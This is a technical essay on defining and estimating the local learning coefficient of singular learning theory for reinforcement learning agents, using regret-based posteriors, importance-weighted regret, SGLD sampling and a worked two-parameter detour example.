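# Defining the local learning coefficient when training data depends on the policy

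## What a learning coefficient needs, and what reinforcement learning does not supply

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how complex a trained neural network is. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe began to develop around the end of the 1990s. A loss function scores how badly each setting of the network's parameters does, and the LLC depends on the shape of this function near the trained parameters. The LLC is low, and the network counts as simple, when a large region of nearby settings does almost as well as the trained one, and it is high when even small changes make the network do much worse.

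Most work with the LLC concerns networks that fit a fixed collection of examples. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, an environment responds with rewards, and the network learns from the record of its own actions. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to this setting to understand which kinds of agents such training tends to produce. The LLC is a property of a function of the parameters, so that function must be chosen before the LLC can be measured. Reinforcement learning has several candidates, which can have different coefficients.

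### Models, losses and degeneracy

A parametrised model is a family of probability distributions p(z | w), one for every setting of a parameter vector w with d entries. For a neural network, w holds all the weights, and z might be a labelled image or a stretch of text. Given n samples z₁, …, zₙ, the standard loss is the average negative log-likelihood,

Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(zᵢ | w),

which is small when the model gives the observed samples high probability. Its average over fresh samples from the true distribution q is the population loss L(w). The theory concerns the geometry of L, but anyone who measures something has only Lₙ.

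Classical statistics mostly assumes a regular model. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix, which records how quickly the distribution changes as the parameters move, is positive definite everywhere. Near its minimum, the loss of a regular model with d parameters is bowl-shaped and can be written as a sum of d squares in suitable coordinates. A model that fails either condition is singular, and neural networks fail both. For example, a hidden unit with the ReLU activation passes positive inputs through and turns negative ones into zero, so doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's function unchanged.

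Daniel Murfet, who helped bring the theory to deep learning, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that these universal symmetries are the boring part. He finds it interesting that different solutions to the same task can differ in degeneracy, meaning how freely the parameters can move without changing what the network computes.

Bayesian learning treats training as reweighting a prior density φ(w) over parameters. After n samples, the posterior density at w is proportional to φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w)). A tempered posterior multiplies the exponent by a constant β, the inverse temperature, and a small β flattens the distribution. In a regular model, the posterior narrows to a Gaussian around the best parameter as n grows. In a singular model, no Gaussian approximates the posterior near the degenerate points, so the theory needs another way to describe the volume of low-loss parameters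 around a minimum.

### The coefficient as a volume exponent

Take a point w₀ at a local minimum of L, and a small ball around it that contains no point of lower loss. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the part of the ball where L(w) − L(w₀) < ε. Watanabe found the general form of this volume for small ε, and Lau and colleagues adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single trained point:

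V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0.

The exponent λ, a positive rational number, is the local learning coefficient. The positive integer m is the multiplicity, which matters mainly for separating cases with the same λ.

With one parameter and L = w², the condition w² < ε means |w| < √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. With L = w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the interval around the flatter minimum is ten times as long, and this ratio grows as ε shrinks.

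The loss x²y² has two parameters, and its minimum is a cross made of both axes. At a given x, the loss stays below ε when |y| < √ε/|x|, so the strip around each arm widens towards the centre. Within the square where |x| and |y| are at most 1, the region with loss below ε has area 2√ε · (2 + log(1/ε)). The power of ε is 1/2 again, but the area also has a factor of log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At ε = 0.0001 the area is about 0.22, compared with 0.04 for the loss x² on the same square, which has λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

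If the loss above its minimum is a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) · …, then λ is the smallest of the numbers 1/(2kⱼ), and m is how many of them tie for smallest. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, explains why this rule is so widely useful. By a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka, a change of coordinates can bring any analytic loss into this product form locally, though it introduces a volume factor that changes the numerators. Watanabe also gives two rules for losses built from separate groups of variables. The coefficient of a sum is the sum of the coefficients, and the coefficient of a product is the smallest of them. So x² + y² has λ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and a regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2.

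The learning coefficient of a singular model can be well below d/2. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, analyzes the loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, which arises from a small neural network with three parameters. Its coefficient is 3/4, half the 3/2 of a regular model with three parameters.

Lau and colleagues interpret λ as a measure of information because, once the error is small, halving it again requires about λ more bits of precision in the parameters. They also prove that a smooth and smoothly invertible change of parameters leaves λ unchanged, but λ still depends on the model. In their counterexample, a single weight w blends two functions, with w⁸ as the share of one and 1 − w⁸ as the share of the other. The function at w = 0 has coefficient 1/16 and the function at w = 1 has coefficient 1/2, regardless of which is more complicated in any ordinary sense.

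The learning coefficient also depends on the data, which is a difficulty for reinforcement learning because the data depend on the policy. Suppose a model predicts a·u + b²·v from two independent inputs u and v with mean zero, and the correct output is always zero. With squared error, the loss is a² times the average of u², plus b⁴ times the average of v², and λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Now suppose v is always zero in the data. The second term vanishes, b no longer affects the loss, and λ drops to 1/2, although the model and the trained point are the same. Wang and Murfet (2026) state in *Patterning* that, in general, changing the data distribution changes the LLC at each minimum.

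### The free energy formula

The volume exponent matters for learning because it controls how much posterior mass a region holds. For a neighbourhood U of w₀, the unnormalised mass is the integral of φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w)) over U, and the free energy Fₙ(U) is minus its logarithm. Low free energy means high mass. Watanabe's free energy formula gives the value for large n:

Fₙ(U) = n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability.

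The free energy of a region is the total loss at its best point, plus a complexity term that grows with the logarithm of the sample size, minus a small correction for multiplicity. The factor exp(−nLₙ) is negligible wherever the loss exceeds its minimum by much more than 1/n, so the mass is roughly the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Its negative logarithm gives the formula's second and third terms.

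The rate at which the formula trades accuracy against simplicity depends on n. If one region's loss is 0.01 higher per sample than another's but its λ is lower by 2, the simpler region has the lower free energy until n/log n passes 2/0.01 = 200, at about 1,460 samples (leaving out the smaller terms). Beyond that, the more accurate region has the lower free energy. Multiplicity has a weaker effect. If two regions have equal loss and equal λ, but m = 2 in one and m = 1 in the other, the first gains mass relative to the second by a factor proportional to log n.

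Watanabe proves the formula assuming that the samples are drawn independently from one true distribution q, that the parameter set is compact, and that the log-likelihood is analytic in w. He also assumes a bound on the variance of the log-likelihood ratio between the best parameter and its neighbours, which holds automatically when some parameter reproduces q exactly. Lau and colleagues concede that it is unclear how reasonable this last assumption is for real data.

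### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can work out λ by algebra for a large network, so researchers estimate it. The idea is to perturb the trained parameters at random, in proportion to a tempered posterior, and see how much the loss rises:

λ̂ = nβ · [average of Lₙ(w) over the samples − Lₙ(w₀)], with β = 1/log n.

Let t = nβ, and suppose the tempered mass around w₀ falls off as t^(−λ). The average excess loss is minus the derivative of the log of that mass with respect to t, so it equals λ/t, and the estimator multiplies it by t to recover λ. For the loss w², the tempered posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/(2t), so the average of w² is 1/(2t) and the estimator returns exactly 1/2. For x²y², the mass also has a logarithmic factor, which lowers the estimate. On the square with sides from −1 to 1 and a million samples, a perfect sampler would return about 0.42 instead of 0.5 even with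 no noise in the loss, and the shortfall shrinks only as 1/log n. The estimator does not give a separate value for m.

In practice the samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves w down the gradient of the loss on a small batch, pulls it back towards w₀ with strength γ to keep it near the trained point, and adds Gaussian noise. Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which are products of weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them, because theory gives their true coefficients. The estimates matched the true values in networks with up to 100 million parameters.

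For other networks, there is no known value to check the estimates against. Murfet said in the same interview that he trusts changes in the estimates more than their absolute values. The estimates also depend on the sampler's settings. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), repeated estimates on the same trained model varied log-linearly with γ, so comparisons between models need identical settings. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, note that values of β other than 1/log n are legitimate and often better behaved. They also show, under assumptions, that the estimate is insensitive to sufficiently weak patterns in the data, so it describes a coarsened version of the true distribution. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a negative estimate means the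 walk found a sizeable region with lower loss than w₀, so w₀ was not a minimum.

This recipe does not check that Lₙ is a log-likelihood, or that it has a minimum at w₀ for a good reason. SGLD produces a number for any differentiable function, so a stable estimate is no evidence that Lₙ was the right function to use.

### Policies, rollouts, return and regret

Reinforcement learning replaces the data set with an environment. At each step the agent receives an observation o and takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state and gives a reward. A network with parameters w computes the policy π_w(a | o), which is the probability of each action given the observation. One episode of states, observations and actions is called a rollout, or trajectory, and written τ. The probability of a rollout, q_w(τ), is the product of the action probabilities, which depend on w, and the environment's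 probabilities, which do not.

The return r(τ) is the sum of the rewards along a rollout, often with a discount on later ones. The expected return R(w) is the average of r(τ) over rollouts from q_w, and training tries to raise it. Elliott and colleagues work with the regret,

G(w) = R_max − R(w),

where R_max is the best expected return that any parameter setting achieves. Regret is zero for an optimal policy and positive otherwise, which makes it look like a loss.

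A rollout's behaviour policy is the policy that produced it. Training is on-policy when the behaviour policy is always the current policy. The agent then generates rollouts, learns from them, discards them, and generates new ones with the updated policy.

### What on-policy training removes

The first requirement that reinforcement learning does not meet is independent samples from one fixed distribution. Within a rollout, each state depends on the previous action, so the steps are not independent. Elliott and colleagues treat whole rollouts as the samples, and rollouts from a single frozen policy are independent and identically distributed. But each update changes the policy, and with it the distribution of the next rollouts. Elliott and colleagues allow for this by letting every rollout have its own behaviour policy, so that the samples are independent but no longer identically distributed.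 This is still an idealisation, because in a real training run the behaviour policy at step 100 depends on the rollouts from steps 1 to 99. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) addresses the same problem with a generalisation bound designed for dependent trajectories, which may come from a different policy than the one being evaluated.

Reinforcement learning also lacks a suitable likelihood. In supervised learning, the probability that a model gives to the correct answers measures how good the model is. A policy also gives probabilities to rollouts, so −log q_w(τ) exists, but it doesn't measure how good the policy is, because a policy that fails reliably gives its failures high probability. The reward measures how good a rollout was, but it is a number with no probability model behind it. Bayes' rule therefore has no likelihood to multiply the prior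 by, which is why Elliott and colleagues build a generalized posterior from the regret.

Elliott and colleagues show that the average regret of the n rollouts at hand cannot score a candidate w. That average estimates the regret of the policies that generated the rollouts. It does not depend on w, so a posterior built on it would always equal the prior.

On-policy training also lacks a training loss that stays the same between updates. For a given environment, the regret G is a fixed function of w, but a training run doesn't have access to it. Instead, each batch of rollouts defines a new loss, whose gradient at the current parameters estimates the gradient of G. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of its introductory course on reinforcement learning, warns that this loss does not approximate performance, even in expectation, and that it loses its connection to performance after one gradient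 step. In supervised learning, one can stop training and measure the geometry of the loss, but an on-policy run produces a series of losses, each valid only at the parameters used to collect its batch.

### A loss with two arguments

Some notation makes the problem easier to see. Let

L(w, w′) = the expected loss of parameters w on data generated by parameters w′.

In supervised learning, the data do not depend on the model's parameters, so w′ has no effect and L(w, w′) is just L(w). In reinforcement learning, both arguments matter. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020), which studies predictive models whose use changes the population they predict, calls the same function the decoupled performative risk and writes the data-generating argument first. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) gives the one-argument risk as the case where the two arguments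 are equal, and notes that evaluating it at a new parameter requires knowing how the data would change if that parameter were in use.

The LLC is defined using the volume of the set of w whose loss is within ε of the minimum, so the loss must be a function of w alone. Here the loss also depends on a second argument, w′. The definition applies only once we specify how to set w′, and that choice affects the LLC.

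Consider an agent with a single weight w. It enters a side room with probability w², and once there it makes a mistake with probability w². Let the loss be the probability of a mistake, and write w′ for the weight that sets how often the agent enters the room and w for the weight that sets how likely it is to make a mistake there. Then L(w, w′) = w′² · w². Suppose training has found the perfect policy, w = 0.

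- If the data always come from the policy under evaluation, w′ = w, the loss is w⁴ and λ = 1/4.
- If the data come from an older policy with w′ = 0.5, the loss is w²/4 and λ = 1/2.
- If the data come from the trained policy itself and stay frozen, w′ = 0, the room never comes up. The loss is zero for every w, the low-loss volume does not shrink at all, and the exponent is 0.

The agent and the trained point are the same in all three cases. Each loss is a legitimate function of w alone, and an estimator would run on any of them. So a report of "the LLC of a policy" is incomplete without the loss and the source of the data.

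### The detour problem

The side-room agent uses one weight for two jobs, which obscures where the degeneracy comes from. A slightly larger problem, with a separate weight for each job, is still small enough to allow exact calculation under any choice of loss.

At the start, the agent chooses between "direct" and "detour". "Direct" ends the episode with reward 1. "Detour" leads to a second choice, where the right action ends the episode with reward 1 and the wrong action ends it with reward 0. The policy has two parameters, x and y, each with absolute value at most 0.9. It takes the detour with probability p = x², and at the second choice it takes the wrong action with probability q = y². Rewards are not discounted. The environment is deterministic, so only three rollouts are possible.

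| Rollout | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 − x² | 1 |
| Detour, then the right action | x²(1 − y²) | 1 |
| Detour, then the wrong action | x²y² | 0 |

The expected return is 1 − x²y², which reaches its maximum of 1 whenever x = 0 or y = 0.

The problem uses squares so that this optimum lies at finite parameters. A real network would normally use a softmax, which converts unrestricted scores into action probabilities and approaches zero only as a score goes to infinity. With a softmax, the problem would have no optimal parameter to draw a ball around, because performance would keep improving along some direction. The limit of 0.9 keeps the parameter set compact and leaves "direct" and the right action with a probability of at least 0.19 each. However, the choice of squares partly determines the shape of the minimum. With p = x⁴ the exponents could be different, as they are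 in the blended model of Lau and colleagues. The detour problem can therefore show how definitions of the coefficient differ from one another, but its particular values are not evidence of what a network would have.

The two kinds of optimal policy generate very different data. At x = 0, y = 0.9, the agent never takes the detour, so its rollouts never show that it would get the second choice wrong 81% of the time. At x = 0.9, y = 0, it takes the detour in 81% of episodes and then always makes the second choice correctly. Both policies earn a return of exactly 1.

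## Defining the coefficient by the regret

One way to choose the second argument of L(w, w′) is to set w′ = w, so that the loss of a candidate policy is its loss on the rollouts it would itself produce. The result is the regret G(w). The data distribution still changes with w, but G includes that change because it averages over all the rollouts that π_w could generate, weighted by how often π_w would generate them. Each w therefore has exactly one regret in a given environment, and Elliott and colleagues apply the volume definition directly to G.

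Training is meant to reduce regret, which is lowest when the network performs as well as it can. A coefficient defined by the regret measures how precisely the parameters must be set for the agent to perform as well as it does. It does not depend on which rollouts a training run happened to collect.

Nobody can compute G exactly for a large environment, so the theory has to show that a finite set of rollouts, possibly produced by other policies, leads to the same geometry as G.

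### From regret to a posterior

The construction starts with the regret of a single rollout, g(τ) = V*(s₀) − r(τ), where V*(s₀) is the best expected return that any policy can achieve from the rollout's start state s₀. Elliott and colleagues use V*(s₀) instead of the overall maximum R_max because comparing with R_max would count a bad start as regret. For example, an agent that begins far from its goal earns a smaller discounted return even if it plays perfectly. If some parameter setting gives an optimal policy, the average of g(τ) over rollouts from π_w is G(w).

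The detour problem has a single start state with V* = 1, so a rollout has regret 1 if it ends in the wrong action and 0 otherwise.

A Bayesian update needs probabilities, but g(τ) is a cost. Elliott and colleagues convert costs into probabilities with a rule they call the Kalman–Todorov duality, which makes probability proportional to exp(−cost). The idea comes from control theory, where it connects acting optimally to predicting optimally. Under this rule, n independent rollouts from one policy w₀ have a joint weight of exp(−g(τ₁)) · … · exp(−g(τₙ)), which equals exp(−n × their average regret).

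That expression applies only to w₀, although it looks like a likelihood. Suppose a policy in the detour problem produces 100 rollouts, and 6 of them end in the wrong action. The average regret is 0.06 and the weight is exp(−6). The candidates (0, 0) and (0.9, 0.9) have true regrets of 0 and about 0.66, but we can't use the 6 failures to evaluate either candidate until we work out how often it would have failed.

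The exponential form has a good argument behind it. Elliott and colleagues draw on a result by Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, who require that updating on two observations in turn give the same answer as updating once on the sum of their losses. Within a broad family of update rules, only the exponential rule satisfies this requirement. However, the requirement does not fix the scale of the loss. A log-likelihood has a natural scale because probabilities add up to one, but the scale of rewards is arbitrary. Doubling every reward doubles g and makes the posterior sharper.

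### Scoring a candidate on another policy's rollouts

The posterior needs an estimate of G(w) for every candidate w, using rollouts that came from behaviour policies w₁, …, wₙ. Start from the definition of the regret as a sum over all possible rollouts, then multiply and divide each term by the probability of the rollout under the behaviour policy wᵢ:

G(w) = Σ_τ q_w(τ) g(τ) = Σ_τ q_wᵢ(τ) · [q_w(τ) / q_wᵢ(τ)] · g(τ).

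The right-hand side is an average over rollouts from wᵢ. So if τᵢ comes from wᵢ, the quantity [q_w(τᵢ)/q_wᵢ(τᵢ)] · g(τᵢ) has an average of exactly G(w). The ratio in brackets is the importance weight. It is large for rollouts that the candidate would produce more often than the behaviour policy did, and small for those it would produce less often. Averaging over the data gives the importance-weighted regret,

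Gₙ(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ [q_w(τᵢ) / q_wᵢ(τᵢ)] · g(τᵢ).

The probability of a rollout includes the environment's transition probabilities, which are usually unknown. They do not depend on the policy, so they cancel in the ratio of the rollout's probabilities under the two policies, leaving the product over time steps of π_w(a | o) / π_wᵢ(a | o). Computing this product requires only the recorded observations and actions, the candidate network, and the probabilities the behaviour policy gave to those actions.

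The division works only if the behaviour policy gives a positive probability to every rollout that the candidate could produce. In the detour problem, take a behaviour policy with x = y = 0.5. It takes the detour a quarter of the time and then errs a quarter of the time, so it fails in 1 rollout out of 16. The importance weight of a failed rollout is x²y² divided by 1/16, and successful rollouts contribute nothing because their regret is 0. With k failures in n rollouts,

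Gₙ(w) = (k/n) · 16x²y².

On average, k/n is 1/16 and the estimate equals the true regret x²y². In 1,000 rollouts there would typically be about 62 failures, give or take 8. If there happen to be 70, the estimate is 1.12 · x²y², which is 12% too large but has exactly the right shape.

Unbiased estimates can still be poor. Suppose the behaviour policy has x = y = 0.1, which fails once in 10,000 rollouts. About 90% of the time, a set of 1,000 rollouts contains no failure, so Gₙ is zero for every candidate. When the set contains one failure, Gₙ is 10 · x²y². Gₙ averages to the correct value over many such sets, but for any single set it is either zero or at least ten times the correct value.

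Gₙ is exactly 0 at every optimal policy of the detour problem, whatever the sample. Not every unbiased estimator of the regret has this property. For example, one could instead subtract the importance-weighted average return from 1. Take the candidate x = 0, which always goes direct and is therefore optimal, and the behaviour policy x = y = 0.5. Each direct rollout has weight 1/0.75, and every other rollout has weight 0. If 77% of the rollouts happen to be direct, instead of the expected 75%, sampling noise alone makes the estimated regret 1 − 0.77/0.75, or about −0.03. Elliott and colleagues note that their estimator is the one that agrees with G on each rollout, not just after averaging.

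The generalized posterior follows by putting Gₙ where the average negative log-likelihood would normally stand:

p(w | Dₙ) = (1/Z) · exp(−nβGₙ(w)) · φ(w).

The data Dₙ consist of pairs (wᵢ, τᵢ), where wᵢ are the parameters that produced the rollout τᵢ. During training, the natural source of the wᵢ is the run's earlier checkpoints, which collected the rollouts.

The posterior is also directly linked to how agents learn. When the candidate equals the behaviour policy, all the importance weights are 1. If we then replace the regret of the whole rollout with the rewards that follow each action, the gradient of Gₙ becomes the estimator used by REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. The same general set-up also covers ordinary density estimation. With a suitable choice of functions, the loss becomes the divergence between the model and the true distribution, and we recover Watanabe's original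 results.

### The free energy of a region of policies

The main theorem of Elliott and colleagues describes how this posterior behaves as the number of rollouts grows. It rests on several assumptions, chiefly that an optimal policy almost always earns the best possible return from its start state. Elliott and colleagues corrected their original statement of this condition after Edmund Lau found an error in it.

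Let w₀ be a local minimum of the regret and U a small region around it. Write λ and m for the learning coefficient and multiplicity of G on U. One part of the theorem gives the unnormalised posterior mass of the region:

Z(U) ≈ C · exp(−nβGₙ(w₀)) · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1).

If w₀ is optimal, Gₙ(w₀) is 0 and the exponential factor is 1, so the mass shrinks only as a power of n, with a logarithmic correction.

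The other part gives the average of nGₙ(w) when w comes from the posterior restricted to U:

average of nGₙ(w) = nGₙ(w₀) + λ/β + a smaller error.

Rearranged, this gives the estimator of λ from supervised learning, applied to regret.

Setting β = 1/log n connects the two parts and gives the free energy formula for reinforcement learning,

Fₙ(U) = nGₙ(w₀) + λ log n + terms that grow more slowly than log n.

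The more detailed version in the paper's appendix includes the term −(m − 1) log log n. The formula has the same form as Watanabe's, with regret in place of the loss.

The behaviour policies affect the leading terms only through Gₙ(w₀). Two teams could collect rollouts with different exploration policies and still obtain the same λ for the same region, because λ is a property of G. This is the best reason to think that the regret solves the problem of policy-dependent data, at least in defining λ.

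The detour problem shows why the source of the rollouts does not affect the coefficient. In this problem, Gₙ(w) is the true regret multiplied by a random number cₙ, whatever mixture of behaviour policies produced the rollouts, provided each policy sometimes fails. As n grows, cₙ approaches 1, as long as failures do not become ever rarer. The posterior after n rollouts is the same as the exact regret would give after cₙ · n rollouts, and log(cₙ · n) differs from log n only by log cₙ, which is small.

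In general, the noise does not reduce to a single factor. The proof uses Hironaka's change of coordinates, in which the regret near an optimal policy becomes a product of even powers, u^(2k), with u and k standing for several coordinates and exponents at once. In these coordinates, Elliott and colleagues show that

Gₙ = u^(2k) − n^(−1/2) · u^k · ξₙ(u),

where ξₙ approaches a Gaussian random function. The factor u^k makes the noise vanish at the optimal policies themselves, so it cannot move the minimum or change the exponent. Watanabe's proof relied on a central limit theorem for identically distributed samples. Rollouts from different policies do not meet that condition, so Elliott and colleagues used Lyapunov's version, which only needs them to be independent, with suitably bounded moments.

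### The critical sample size

As in supervised learning, the free energy formula lets the posterior favour a worse but simpler solution until n is large enough. Let region U₁ contain a simple policy w₁ and region U₂ a more complex policy w₂ with lower regret. Define δG = Gₙ(w₁) − Gₙ(w₂) and δλ = λ(U₂) − λ(U₁), both positive. Subtracting the two free energies gives

Fₙ(U₁) − Fₙ(U₂) ≈ n · δG − δλ · log n.

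This is negative, in favour of U₁, until n reaches the critical sample size n*, where

n*/log n* = δλ/δG.

Suppose that δλ = 10 and δG = 0.01, so the complex policy earns one hundredth more return per episode and its coefficient is higher by 10. The ratio is 1,000, and the solution is n* ≈ 9,118 rollouts, since the natural logarithm of 9,118 is 9.118. (The equation has another solution just above n = 1, where a formula for large n means nothing.)

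The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the free energy. The formula gives odds of about 19,000 to 1 in favour of the simple policy at 8,000 rollouts, and about 2,700 to 1 in favour of the complex one at 10,000. Elliott and colleagues call such a switch a Bayesian phase transition. From this they predict that agents trained by gradient descent should also improve in sudden steps, with regret falling and the LLC rising at each step. They report this pattern in gridworld agents.

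A trade-off between regret and complexity does not guarantee a transition. The function n/log n is at least e, about 2.72, for n above 1, so if δλ/δG is below e, as with δλ = 1 and δG = 0.5, the policy with lower regret has the lower free energy at every sample size.

The value of n* also depends on the unit of reward, which is arbitrary. Doubling all rewards raises δG to 0.02 and lowers n* from about 9,100 to about 4,170. The coefficients λ describe the shape of the regret near each policy and stay the same, because multiplying G by a constant changes the constant in the volume law but not the exponent.

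The terms that the formula leaves out are a further difficulty. According to the essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, singular learning theory's approximation becomes exact for large enough n, but its errors at finite n can be very large in a high-dimensional network, perhaps exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. As a rough example, suppose that the simple region also has an advantage in the constant term, worth 0.01 per parameter in log-volume, in a network with a million parameters. The total advantage is then 10,000, which moves the switch from about 9,100 rollouts to about 1.01 million. Elliott and colleagues likewise warn that a change of prior can delay or remove a transition, and they treat the importance of the neglected terms as an empirical question.

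It is also unclear what n should mean in a training run. The paper suggests counting every rollout that gradient descent has used so far, but describes the exact relation between the posterior and the outcome of training as an open problem. Each gradient step in its gridworld runs drew on 9,600 parallel environments, so if we counted literally, a switch at 9,118 rollouts would fall within the first step. It seems more reasonable to use the formula to predict the order in which policies appear than the timing of transitions.

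### How the estimator runs

Elliott and colleagues estimate λ for a trained network with a version of the SGLD method that Lau and colleagues developed for supervised learning. In the original method, the researcher shuffles a fixed data set once and cuts it into batches. At each step, the sampler computes a gradient on the next batch. The version for reinforcement learning has no fixed data set.

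The chain starts at the trained parameters w*. At step j, the current parameters w_{j−1} define a slightly perturbed policy. That policy plays a fresh batch of episodes, and those episodes alone supply the gradient estimate. The update is

w_j = w_{j−1} + (s/2) · [−nβ · (gradient estimate) + γ(w* − w_{j−1})] + √s · η,

where s is the step size, γ the localisation strength, and η standard Gaussian noise. The next step then begins with new episodes from w_j. (In practice the authors also rescale the step for each parameter according to the size of its recent gradients.) The estimate uses the average regret along the chain, after an initial stretch that they discard.

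The behaviour policy at each step is the current policy, so the importance weights are all 1 when the sampler computes the gradient, and each rollout contributes g(τ) times the gradient of log q_w(τ). Suppose the chain in the detour problem has reached x = 0.1, y = 0.5. The policy then takes the detour in 1% of all episodes and fails in 0.25% of all episodes. A failed rollout contributes a gradient of (2/x, 2/y) = (20, 4), so the average over many rollouts is 0.0025 × (20, 4) = (0.05, 0.01), which matches the exact gradient of x²y² at that point. A batch of 4,800 episodes would contain 12 failures on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the estimate from a single batch would typically be off by around 30%.

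Elliott and colleagues considered an alternative in which all rollouts come from w* and importance weights correct for the perturbation. They note that both versions have the same expected gradient, and they chose fresh rollouts because these typically give less variance. However, the expected gradients are equal only if the positivity condition holds. At the optimal policy x = 0, y = 0.5, no rollout from w* ever includes the detour, so reweighting those rollouts cannot account for the failures that become possible when x moves. A softmax policy keeps every probability above zero, but in practice the sample will also lack rollouts that w* produces once in a billion episodes.

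Sampling new episodes at every step makes the gradient estimates point on average along the gradient of G, rather than that of Gₙ for a fixed set of n rollouts. The chain therefore approximates the annealed posterior, which is proportional to exp(−nβG(w)) times the prior. The estimate depends on n and β only through their product, so n is no longer a number of rollouts. Elliott and colleagues prove that an ideal sampler from this distribution gives the same λ in the limit of large nβ, but they do not prove convergence for SGLD itself. With a constant step size, SGLD is likely to have a bias that nobody has quantified, and existing guarantees for shrinking step sizes rely on assumptions that neural networks typically violate.

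Sampling at each checkpoint used 5 chains of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 starting configurations per step, nβ = 1,000, γ = 200 and a step size of one millionth. This required 144 million configurations and about five hours on a GPU per checkpoint. The usual number of chains is four, but a fifth was added because the average regret varied more between chains than losses do in supervised learning.

The settings were chosen to avoid three failures. If γ and the step size are small while nβ is high, the sampler trains the agent and spends much of its time at policies better than w*. If γ and nβ are small and the step size is high, the chain drifts to policies that do no better than a generic one. If γ is large and nβ is small, the chain stays so close to w* that noise hides the rise in regret.

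Drifting to generic policies is a particular problem for regret because regret is bounded. In supervised learning, the cross-entropy loss can grow without limit, so it remains informative in regions where the model does badly. If an agent's return lies between 0 and 1, its regret is at most 1, so with nβ = 1,000 no estimate can exceed 1,000, whatever the true coefficient is.

G depends on the discount factor and the distribution of start states, so the estimate depends on them too. Elliott and colleagues point out that one can choose a single discount factor and start distribution and estimate the coefficients of differently trained agents under them. The estimates then refer to the same function.

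### The detour problem under the regret

The expected return of the detour problem is 1 − x²y², and its maximum is 1, so

G(x, y) = x²y².

The optimal policies form a cross, x = 0 or y = 0. Near a point (0, y₀) with y₀ ≠ 0, y² is close to y₀², so the regret x²y² behaves like y₀²x² and the coefficient is λ = 1/2 with m = 1. The same holds along the other arm. At the origin both factors are zero, and the rule for products of even powers gives λ = 1/2 with m = 2.

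The area where the regret is below 10⁻⁸ is about 28 times as large in a square of side 0.2 around the origin as in a square of the same size around (0, 0.5). For regret below 10⁻¹², the ratio is about 50.

The size of the neighbourhood matters for points near the centre. A square of the same size around (0, 0.05) contains the origin, so the volume inside it follows the law with m = 2. Seeing m = 1 at that point requires a smaller square. Lau and colleagues state the corresponding condition for their local formula, that the chosen point must be at least as degenerate as any other minimum in its neighbourhood.

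The regret coefficient is the same for both kinds of optimal policy. The agent at (0, 0.9), which never takes the detour, and the agent at (0.9, 0), which usually does, both have λ = 1/2 and m = 1, because x and y play symmetrical roles in the regret. The first agent can lose return only by starting to take the detour, and the second only by starting to make mistakes. All the minima have zero regret, so the problem also has no critical sample size.

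An estimate would not give 1/2 at every one of these points. The table shows what a perfect sampler would return with γ = 200 if it could evaluate the regret without noise. The values come from integrating directly over the annealed posterior.

| Optimal policy (x, y) | λ | m | Estimate at nβ = 1,000 | Estimate at nβ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.8) | 1/2 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| (0, 0.2) | 1/2 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
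| (0, 0) | 1/2 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

At nβ = 1,000 the estimates differ by a factor of about 20 between policies whose true coefficients are equal. The localisation term pulls the sampler towards w*, so where the regret rises slowly, the sampler reaches only tiny regrets. Elliott and colleagues prove that the limit of the estimate for large nβ does not depend on γ, and at nβ = 1,000,000 the estimates at points on the arm are close to 1/2. The estimate at the origin converges much more slowly, because the volume there has the extra logarithmic factor.

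The table shows that, at a finite nβ, the estimate depends on both the exponent and the steepness of the regret, so a difference between two policies can come from either. The ranking is still informative, since the origin does have the most low-regret volume around it. The table does not mean that the gridworld estimates are off by such factors, because these settings suited a large convolutional network and a toy problem with two parameters has a different scale.

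## Freezing the rollouts

Estimating the regret's coefficient requires new episodes at every sampling step, because each candidate policy generates its own data. It is simpler to record rollouts from the trained policy once and measure the geometry of an ordinary loss on that fixed data set. In the notation L(w, w′), the data argument w′ stays at the trained parameters w* while w varies.

The natural loss for a set of rollouts is the negative log-likelihood, which is low when a candidate policy would often produce the same rollouts. Averaged over everything the trained policy might do, and shifted to be zero at w*, it becomes

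K(w) = KL(q_w* ‖ q_w) = Σ_τ q_w*(τ) · log[q_w*(τ) / q_w(τ)].

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the rollout distributions of the two policies. It is zero when both policies give every rollout the same probability, and positive otherwise. It can be called the self-imitation loss. The environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio, as they do in importance weights, leaving the divergence between the two policies' action probabilities at each observation, summed along the trained policy's rollout.

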